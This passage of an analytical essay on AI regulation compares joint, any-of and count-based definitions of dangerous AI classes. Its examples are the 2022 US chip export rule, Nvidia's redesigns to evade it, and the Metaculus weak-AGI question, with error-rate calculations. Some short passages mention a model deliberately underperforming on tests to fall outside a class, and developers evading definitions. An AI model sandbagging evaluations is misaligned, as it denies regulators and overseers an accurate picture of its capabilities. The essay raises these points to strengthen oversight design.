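Neither of California's indicators compares a model with other models, so the class will grow as training runs and revenues grow. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to change either threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend its compute threshold by delegated act.

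## Two older joint definitions: a chip export rule and a forecasting question

California's two-part definition of a large frontier developer has applied for less than a year, too short a time to show how companies respond to it, but two other joint definitions have longer records. A US export rule of October 2022 covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. About a month later, Chinese suppliers were offering an Nvidia chip that fell outside the rule because its data exchange was slower. In January 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question that requires a single AI system to meet four criteria, one of which refers to a contest that nobody runs any more.

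### Two conditions for a controlled chip

The US government wanted to stop China from using advanced chips to design weapons, plan military operations and run surveillance systems. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a Commerce Department rule, exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions together:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions but leaving out ordinary working memory.
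- Its processing performance was at least 4,800, a figure obtained by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The rule listed four ways to reach that figure, for different types of processor and combinations of them, so the processing condition was itself an any-of definition. Officials would normally refuse an export licence for a chip the rule covered.

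Both conditions were easy to check, because the bureau relied on the highest figures that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. As with the EU's compute threshold, a company could work out in advance whether the rule would cover its product. It could also use the same figures to design a product that the rule didn't cover.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold. Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters report in November that server makers in China were offering a new version, the A800, which ran at 400. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* says that the other main specifications were the same or almost so. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to go faster. The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that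 someone could reprogram to reach 600.

The H800 was a similar version of Nvidia's newer H100. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the H800's links to other chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Nvidia had a strong commercial motive for these designs. Fortune (2023) reports that an earlier US restriction, in August 2022, had put about $400 million of expected quarterly sales in China at risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the designs were also legal.

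A joint definition is easy to evade if even one indicator is cheap to lower. Suppose that bringing indicator *i* below its threshold costs a company *c*ᵢ. The cost of leaving a class that requires all the indicators is then only the smallest of these costs:

cost of leaving a joint class = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

To take a product out of an any-of class, a company has to lower every indicator that the product satisfies. By contrast, Nvidia cut the A100's link speed by a third and left almost everything else unchanged.

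The government had good reason to care about link speed, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. According to Fortune, fast links make chips especially suitable for data centres and supercomputers. Slower links did make training harder, but engineers found ways to compensate.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its engineers describe the slower links as a challenge for demanding work. They fitted each server of eight chips with eight fast network cards, and scheduled calculations so that chips could compute and exchange data at the same time. They also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual calculations across several chips and depends heavily on fast links. This shows that chips outside the definition could train a leading model,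 though not how much time or money H100s would have saved.

### The replacement of October 2023

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition. The bureau explained that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it already controlled. CSET notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the link-speed condition. In one reply to a public comment, the bureau still says that it is keeping the transfer rate, but the new criteria don't include it, and the bureau's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), confirms the removal.

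A data-centre chip now falls under the strictest controls if its processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The bureau added it because a buyer could otherwise match one restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. Chips somewhat below these limits fall into a lower tier, for which an exporter to China must notify the government, which decides within 25 days whether the sale needs a licence.

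Five invented data-centre chips show how the criteria work.

| Processing performance | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Treatment for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 800 | 6.0 | licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 | 260 | 6.2 | licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 | 400 | 4.0 | advance notice |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 | outside these controls |
| 1,500 | 200 | 7.5 | outside these controls |

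Three chips like the one in the second row have the same total performance as the first chip, but the density condition stops a buyer from using them to get around the rule. The new definition is any-of, but one of its alternatives is still a joint condition that a company can evade. The fourth chip falls outside the rule because its performance is spread over a larger area, and the fifth because its total performance is just below 1,600. Both workarounds have a drawback, since a larger chip costs more to make and a buyer needs more of the weaker chips. Neither workaround applied to the A800, which DIGITIMES lists among the products affected by the new rule.

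Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay just under the new limits. In April 2025 the company disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The requirement used link speed as an indicator again, this time joined to memory bandwidth by "or". In January 2026 the bureau began to consider applications for some more powerful chips case by case instead of normally refusing them. To qualify, a chip must have a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This joint definition covers the chips that get *lighter* treatment, so a manufacturer can't qualify by lowering only one of the two figures.

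### What the link-speed condition achieved

The original joint definition had the sensible purpose of not interfering unduly with ordinary trade, an approach the bureau describes as "calibrated". For example, a chip for computer games may calculate very quickly but be poorly suited to a large cluster, and a condition on link speed can exclude it from the rule.

Once the bureau dropped the link-speed condition, it needed another way to spare such products. It exempted chips that score below 4,800 and that the manufacturer neither designs nor markets for data centres. Gaming chips that reach 4,800 can still go to China, but the exporter has to give notice first. The link-speed condition had therefore been useful, and its replacement is less objective because it depends partly on how a company advertises its product. The flaw in the 2022 rule was that it relied on a feature Nvidia could reduce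 without making its chips much less useful for training AI.

The same flaw can occur in a definition of dangerous AI systems whenever the developer can easily change one of the indicators. For example, a vendor could get around Campbell's persistence indicator by switching off memory between sessions. The system would then fall outside the class but remain just as good at breaking into networks. This evasion would be even easier than Nvidia's, because a customer could add memory again, whereas nobody could restore the A800's link speed.

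The chip rule is a weaker guide to indicators that measure skill. Nvidia could lower one specification without changing the rest, but a developer that wanted its model to fail a cyber range might have to damage programming skills that customers pay for, or get the model to hide its ability during the test. Nvidia also had a law to avoid and a large market to protect. Nobody has to apply Campbell's definition, so the fact that no company has tried to evade it is only weak evidence that it would hold up.

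### Four criteria for one system

The Metaculus question was meant to be hard to satisfy by accident. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the site, wrote it to find out when forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI system. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one system that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", in which judges try to tell a program from a person in conversation
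- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

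The system must also be "unified", able for instance to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees while playing. The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, or if its developers confidently and credibly state that it meets the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts of his choice settle disputes by majority vote.

Language models have met the two written-test criteria in substance, or come very close. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile in SAT mathematics and got 87.5% on WinoGrande, the version of the Winograd test that the question gives as an example. Neither result formally meets its criterion, because GPT-4 just missed the 90% Winograd threshold and OpenAI didn't run the SAT exactly as the question requires. Today's models are far stronger, so it would be surprising if none could reach 90% on WinoGrande.

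Later versions of the Metaculus question remove one obstacle, the original requirement that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A company that trains on much of the public web could hardly have proved that it met this requirement.

It is unclear whether AI has met the Atari criterion. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, one trader commenting on the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* claims that AI has met every criterion except the Turing test and the requirement of a unified system. Another replies that nobody has solved the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required degree. The comments are undated and cite no test results, so they show only that people who follow the subject disagree.

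### A contest that no longer exists

The Turing test criterion is the clearest case of an obsolete indicator. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a forum post from May 2023, explains that the Loebner contest was last held in 2019, in a very different format without judges, and then discontinued. The post considers the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge, unlike a fixed exam paper, can look for each system's particular weaknesses.

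The words "of the type" keep the criterion usable by letting a similar test take the contest's place. Another question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), depended on the contest itself, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month after it opened. Even with the more flexible wording, somebody has to organise a similar test and convince others that it is comparable. Metaculus' administrators take the criterion to require reasonably well-informed judges who actively try to expose the machine.

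The best-known recent result falls short of that. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* cites an experiment in which participants picked GPT-4.5, instructed to act human, over the actual person 73% of the time when asked which was human. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, and seeming human for that long is much easier than doing so under long questioning by an expert. The criterion therefore remains unresolved in substance as well as formally, though a current model might well pass if someone ran a suitable test.

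A joint definition can be satisfied no earlier than its slowest indicator. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which any system first demonstrates each ability, the date *T* on which one system has demonstrated all four obeys:

*T* ≥ max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

Once the other three criteria are almost certain to be met, further progress on them barely changes the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives each of them a 99% chance of being met by the end of 2027 and the Turing test a 40% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of meeting all four is about 39%. Even certainty on the other three would raise it only to 40%.

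### Why the forecast moved later

In February 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 21 October 2027. By the end of August it had moved six months earlier, to 19 April 2027. By the end of October it had moved later again, to 17 October 2027, and in July 2026 the site's list of questions gave 23 August 2028. The forecast moved 16 months later in the 11 months after August 2025, while Mythos Preview and other new models raised scores on many benchmarks.

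Forecasters on Metaculus have not agreed on an explanation. The site lets users propose and vote on "key factors". In October 2025, a war over Taiwan had the most votes, followed by an AI becoming an art student in Vienna, apparently a joke. More serious suggestions, such as delays in getting power and construction permits, had one vote or none.

A trader on Manifold gives a more specific reason for delay, though in a different market with its own Turing test. The trader argues that a result may come years after models are able to pass, because someone has to bother to run the test and companies train their leading models not to pass themselves off as human. That would apply to the Metaculus criterion too, but one trader's view of another market can't explain why some 1,800 forecasters moved their median.

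The median might also have moved later just because time passed. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. Straight-line interpolation between these dates puts about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026. If forecasters had only removed the dates that had passed and scaled up the rest of their forecast proportionally, the new median would have been about July 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier than that. So the median could have moved later without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI, although the calculation doesn't show what forecasters were thinking.

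The median forecast for a more demanding Metaculus question, on the first "general" AI system rather than the first "weakly general" one, moved earlier instead, from June 2033 in October 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. If forecasters had come to expect slower progress overall, this date would probably have moved later too. The difference is consistent with something in the weaker question's own criteria delaying its resolution. But the weaker question's median could also have moved later just because early dates passed without it resolving. That would affect the stronger question less, since far fewer forecasters expected the stronger system so soon.

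### The case for requiring all four

The question was designed to exclude narrow systems. In 2020, a program built for one task could do very well at it and be useless at everything else. If meeting any one of the four criteria had been enough, a specialised language model or a game-playing program might have resolved the question without being general. The rule about unified systems serves the same purpose, because a developer could otherwise connect four specialised programs and call them one. The design has worked in this respect, as no narrow system had resolved the question by July 2026.

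The drawback is that the question may stay open long after most people would call some system weakly general. That is mainly a nuisance for a forecasting site, but a safety rule with the same structure could leave a dangerous model outside the class just because nobody had run the last test. This could easily happen with Campbell's suite, since Epoch's collection of results covers only part of it.

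A regulator has more options than Metaculus. It can order a developer to run the missing test, or accept a harder one in its place. Where no suitable test exists, it can treat the indicator as satisfied until the developer shows otherwise. OpenAI took a similar approach when it applied safeguards to Astra after it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability.

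## How the definitions compare on errors, lifespan and evasion

A joint definition can leave out a dangerous system because nobody ran one of the required tests, or because one of them gave the wrong result. Each added indicator raises the chance of such a wrong result. An any-of definition can instead include a harmless system because of a single wrong result.

### Five fallible indicators

Suppose each of five indicators detects 90% of the systems that truly belong to a class (the members) and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. Suppose also that they err independently, so a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. If *q* is the chance that a system satisfies any given indicator, the chance that it satisfies at least *k* of *n* is:

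P(at least *k* of *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *m*) × *q*^*m* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *m*), summed from *m* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* indicators from *n*, and *q* is 0.9 for members and 0.1 for non-members.

A joint rule requires all five indicators, so it detects 0.9⁵, or 59%, of members and wrongly flags 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of non-members. An any-of rule misses a member only if all five indicators miss it, so it detects 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, of members. But it also flags every non-member that at least one indicator wrongly flags, which is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of non-members.

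For a three-of-five rule, the chances of satisfying exactly three, four and five indicators have to be added together:

- members: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 99.1%
- non-members: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%

The count rule makes less than a tenth as many errors of each kind as a single indicator, because it gives a wrong verdict only when three mistakes occur at once.

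This advantage depends on the indicators erring independently. If all five always give the same result, a system satisfies either all of them or none, so every rule returns to 90% and 10%. The table also shows a middle case, in which the indicators share one result half the time and err independently the other half.

| Rule | Independent: detected / wrongly flagged | Half shared: detected / wrongly flagged | Always the same: detected / wrongly flagged |
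|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 59% / 0.001% | 75% / 5.0% | 90% / 10% |
| Three of five | 99.1% / 0.9% | 95% / 5.4% | 90% / 10% |
| Any-of | 99.999% / 41% | 95% / 25% | 90% / 10% |

In the middle case, the joint rule wrongly flags one non-member in 20 instead of one in 100,000. The three-of-five rule wrongly flags only slightly more non-members and misses far fewer members.

### One dimension behind many benchmarks

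Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although Epoch swaps these two figures in one place.

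Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the dimensions behind models' scores on the 39 benchmarks in Epoch's capabilities index. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then does the same for the variation that remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Claude. The remaining components looked like noise. Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

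Other analyses find an even stronger first dimension. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, reports that it accounts for 79% of the variation across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 10 benchmarks and 156 models. The two results are not independent, because both use scores from the company Artificial Analysis.

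Part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2019 model does worse than a 2025 model on almost anything, so any two benchmarks that include both will agree. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the first dimension's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall at all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by period and found that the first component's share peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then dropped to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The last group contains only four models, so this is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised. Benchmarks probably agree less about new models released within a few months of each other, which are the models a regulator usually has to classify.

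The correlation of 0.73 also can't be used directly in the calculation for five indicators, because that calculation requires the correlation between *errors*, meaning how often two indicators are wrong together on systems with the same true status. Two indicators can also agree because both are right. If half of all models are members and two indicators each have the 90% and 10% rates, their results have a correlation of 0.64 even when their errors are independent. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors directly without knowing which models are dangerous.

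There is still good reason to expect shared errors. If testers use the same weak scaffold or token limit for five benchmarks, they may underestimate a model on all five. A definition based only on benchmarks should therefore be treated as having fewer indicators than it lists, and the choice between a joint and a count rule will matter less than it would if the errors were independent.

One benchmark may not be enough. Zhu tested how well the other benchmarks predict scores on four that imitate paid work. A single general index explained 77% of the variation, and a version with three dimensions explained 81%. The three-dimensional version did better with the simpler statistical methods, which fitted best, but worse with others. So the extra benchmarks seem to add a little information.

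Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Epoch thinks the Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world. If that is right, the correlations result from how companies have trained models so far, and a regulator that had dropped its biology test as redundant would miss a model trained mainly for biology.

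### Adding access and deployment

Access and deployment features are less redundant because a model's scores don't determine who may use it or whether it remembers earlier sessions. Most existing thresholds omit access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that company policies and compute rules impose duties on developers but hardly address who may obtain the capability.

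Campbell, who published a revised version of his paper in the journal *Computers* in May 2026, requires both kinds of indicator. He treats access as a separate condition, not as further evidence of skill at cyberattack, and this changes the error rates in two ways.

The joint rule detects more members than the 59% figure suggests, because an assessor can check most of the indicators by inspection. If the capability test detects 90% of capable systems and the assessor is right 99% of the time about each of the other four indicators, the rule detects 0.9 × 0.99⁴, or 86%, of members.

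But it also wrongly flags far more than 0.001% of the systems that matter, because that figure applies only to systems that lack all five properties. A typical commercial agent product built on a weak model lacks only the capability. If the capability test wrongly flags 10% of weak models, the definition wrongly includes 0.1 × 0.99⁴, or 9.6%, of such products. The other four indicators rarely correct a mistaken capability test, because the product does satisfy them.

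Access is also a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot show. Anterola and colleagues instead multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through an API, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. Suppose a restricted model would add $2 billion a year in expected harm if anyone could use it, and restriction cuts its exposure to a tenth. It would still add $200 million a year, twice as much as a weaker public model that adds $100 million, but a definition that requires open access would include only the weaker model.

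Multiplying by exposure factors is better in principle, but Anterola and colleagues describe their factors as illustrative assumptions, and these have the weakest evidence of any part of their model. Until someone measures how much restrictions reduce misuse, a yes-or-no condition is easier to apply consistently.

### Averages and minimums

When every test has the same threshold, each rule compares that threshold with a different summary of the scores. A joint rule uses the lowest score, an any-of rule the highest, and a three-of-five rule the third highest. A composite index usually uses the average.

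Hendrycks and colleagues use an average in *A Definition of AGI*. They count an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult, and divide cognition into ten equally weighted domains taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 had this profile:

| Domain | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 100% |
| Mathematics | 100% |
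| Reasoning about new problems | 70% |
| Working memory | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% |
| Vision | 40% |
| Hearing | 60% |
| Speed | 30% |

The average is 57%, although GPT-5 scored nothing at all for storing new memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, so excellent mathematics shouldn't compensate for having no lasting memory. He proposes scoring the same profile with generalised means:

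*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the *n* scores multiplied together. At *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

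The next table shows the formula's results for GPT-5's profile and for a hypothetical model that differs only in scoring 30% for storing memories. Fourati considers the same improvement.

| Summary | GPT-5 | With 30% for storing memories |
|---|---|---|
| Average (*p* = 1) | 57% | 60% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 15% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

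One improvement raises the average by three points and the geometric mean by almost forty. However, GPT-5's geometric mean is largely an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of 0.0001%, which gives a result of 15%. A floor of 0.1% would give 31%, and a floor of 1% would give 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to justify one floor over another.

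Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (He starts from a slightly different average for GPT-5, 58%.) He argues that these figures are realistic because they are close to the models' scores on certain hard reasoning benchmarks. This is weak support, because it covers only two models and a harder or easier benchmark would have given different scores. His general objection to averages doesn't depend on this comparison.

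The objection affects how people measure progress towards AGI more than which models belong to the class. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%. No domain can score above 100%, so a model can average 100% only with full marks in every domain, and the same is true for every generalised mean. Their definition is therefore joint, even though their score is an average. If a regulator set the cut-off at 60% instead, the choice of mean would determine which models were in the class.

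The right way to summarize a model's dangerous capabilities depends on how they combine to cause harm. When every stage of an attack must succeed, ranking models by their overall chance of success gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean of their chances at each stage. Suppose model X has a 90% chance of success at each of three stages and 10% at a fourth, while model Y has 60% at all four. X has the higher average (70% against 60%), but Y is more likely to complete the attack (13% against 7%).

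This assumes that the model works alone. If a human attacker carries out the fourth stage with an 80% chance of success, the attacker succeeds 58% of the time with X and 17% with Y. A rule that requires a minimum at every stage suits a class of autonomous attackers, but it can exclude the model that would help a skilled criminal most.

### What each mistake costs

Brundage and colleagues note that people differ in how willing they are to accept unnecessary audits or dangerous systems that escape scrutiny. The choice of rule should depend on how costly each mistake is and how common dangerous systems are:

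expected cost per system = *d* × (share of members missed) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *d*) × (share of non-members flagged) × (cost of a false alarm)

where *d* is the proportion of systems that are dangerous. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous and assessors use the five independent indicators.

| Indicators required | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Chance that a model satisfying exactly this many is dangerous |
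|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 8.2 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Four | 1.6 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Three | 0.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Two | 0.01 | 80 | 0.2% |
| One | 0.0002 | 401 | 0.003% |

Requiring three indicators instead of four avoids about 1.5 misses and causes about eight more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring two instead of three is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 441 times as bad. Requiring all five makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 15 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to imagine for dangerous systems.

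The cost of a false alarm depends on what the developer of a flagged model has to do. Suppose that missing a dangerous model adds a 0.5% chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage, an expected cost of $50 million. If the developer only has to file a report that costs $50,000 to prepare, a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and two indicators should be enough. If the developer has to do $1 million of further testing, a miss costs 50 times as much, and the best rule requires three. If the developer has to halt work at a cost of $100 million, a miss costs half as much as a false alarm, and the best rule requires four.

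So a regulator could use the same five indicators for all three duties and require a different number for each. It also wouldn't need precise estimates of harm, because requiring three indicators is the best choice for any ratio between 5.4 and 441. Errors shared by the indicators are a bigger problem, because they mean a model that satisfies four indicators is less likely to be dangerous than the table suggests.

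The regulator should fix these numbers before anyone sees the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends setting capability thresholds when designing an evaluation instead of debating them while it runs, and the same applies to the rule that combines the indicators. Otherwise, a company whose model meets three of five indicators could argue after seeing the results that the rule should require four.

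Some tests hardly ever raise a false alarm. If a model breaks into a properly isolated test network by itself, it has shown that it can do so, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor scaffold. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) build this asymmetry into a model of testing. They assume that a system always fails tests beyond its true level of danger and sometimes fails easier ones, so the highest level that any test detects is a lower limit on the true level. When tests can miss a capability but never raise a false alarm, an any-of rule is best, because each extra test catches more members of the class and adds no false alarms. Under a joint rule, a model can drop out of the class by underperforming on a single test.

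Even this approach detects a crossing late. In the simplest version of their model, the chance of noticing that a system has passed a threshold is:

P(detected) = 1 − e^(−*r* × *x*)

where *x* is how far the system has gone past the threshold and *r* measures how well the tests cover that range. If *r* is 0.5, the chance is 39% when the system is one unit past the threshold and 86% when it is four units past. If no tests cover the range just above the threshold, *r* is zero there, and the crossing goes unnoticed until the system reaches the next range that someone tests. High-quality biological tests are scarce, so a gap of this kind is more likely there than in cyberattack. Biological question tests can also raise false alarms, so a single pass is weaker evidence of danger than a completed attack.

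### How the rules age

Akhtar and colleagues (2026, cited in Zhu) found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more often saturated. Once nearly every new frontier model passes a test, the effect on a definition that uses the test depends on how the definition combines its indicators.

Under an any-of rule, one saturated test is enough to put every new frontier model in the class. Under a joint rule, that test no longer excludes any models, but the remaining tests still distinguish between them. A three-of-five rule still distinguishes between models when two tests are saturated, but not when three are. If each of five tests has an even chance of being saturated, independently of the others, the chance that the rule still distinguishes between models is 3% for the any-of rule, 50% for the three-of-five rule and 97% for the joint rule.

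The joint rule's long lifespan is partly misleading, because the rule may end up depending on a single test. Its advantage in lifespan also shrinks if the tests saturate together, which may happen if one general ability drives most scores. If all five tests saturate at once, every rule fails at the same time.

A definition's error rates can also change well before it stops working. After two of the five tests saturate, the three-of-five rule requires passing only one of the remaining three, so it wrongly flags 27% of non-members, up from 0.9%. The joint rule then wrongly flags only 0.1% and detects 73% of members, up from 59%.

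A test that nobody can run any more has the reverse effect. If assessors count the missing indicator as unsatisfied, a joint rule can no longer be met once it loses one test, while an any-of rule can still be met until it loses them all. The main risk to a joint definition is therefore that a test disappears, while for an any-of definition it is that a test becomes too easy.

### The definitions side by side

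| Definition | Combination rule | Baseline | Who measures | What makes it go out of date | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell's Mythos-class | joint, with alternatives inside the capability indicator | previous generation, or completing a range | operators, partly from outside tests | tests saturate and agent features become standard | switch off memory between sessions |
| Magic's coding threshold | one score | fixed score | the developer | most strong models pass | specialise in another field |
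| METR's template for models that need less scrutiny | joint | scores from early 2024 | the developer | ordinary models exceed the scores | revise the tests or scores |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | any-of, with one joint route | pace without AI help | the developer | nobody can observe that pace any more | attribute progress to people |
| Anterola and colleagues' AI research threshold | one measure of pace | fixed earlier period | outside auditors, as proposed | the index runs out of hard tests | delay a release |
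| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | any-of, with demanding alternatives | none | the developer | the supporting tests saturate | interpret "many" or "hardened" strictly |
| OpenAI's High biology level | one description | tools available in 2021 | the developer | the supporting tests saturate | interpret "meaningful" help strictly |
| EU systemic-risk class | any-of, with weighed criteria | most advanced models, plus fixed compute | the provider, then the Commission | training becomes cheaper and runs grow | choose favourable tests |
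| California's large developers | joint | fixed compute and revenue | the developer | training runs and revenues grow | keep revenue below the limit |
| Chip rule of 2022 | joint | fixed specifications | the manufacturer | manufacturers redesign their chips | slow the links between chips |
| Metaculus question | joint | human results and fixed scores | developers or testers, with a panel for disputes | a contest closes | leave one test unrun |

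Companies can evade numerical definitions and verbal ones in different ways. If the limit is a number, such as a link speed or a revenue figure, a company can design its product or business around it. A word like "hardened" is harder to plan around, but the company can dispute its meaning once the results are in. A regulator can respond to the first kind of evasion by changing the number or adding an alternative, while the second requires someone outside the company to interpret the wording.

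In most rows, the party that measures the indicators would also bear the resulting duties. Its mistakes are therefore unlikely to be random, and how much they matter depends on how the definition combines the indicators. Suppose a dangerous system satisfies five indicators, and the company has a 30% chance of finding an excuse to mark each one unsatisfied. A joint definition includes the system only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), while an any-of definition includes it 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵). Independent measurement is therefore much more important for Campbell's definition than for OpenAI's Critical level, if the company reads each condition in the same self-serving way.

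Over time, fixed scores and compute limits also tend to bring more ordinary systems into the stricter category. Companies have good reason to point this out, because the duties cost them money. A baseline that moves with the frontier, or a joint definition that includes a test nobody runs, can instead leave dangerous systems out. The companies that develop those systems benefit from the mistake, so a regulator can't count on them to report it.
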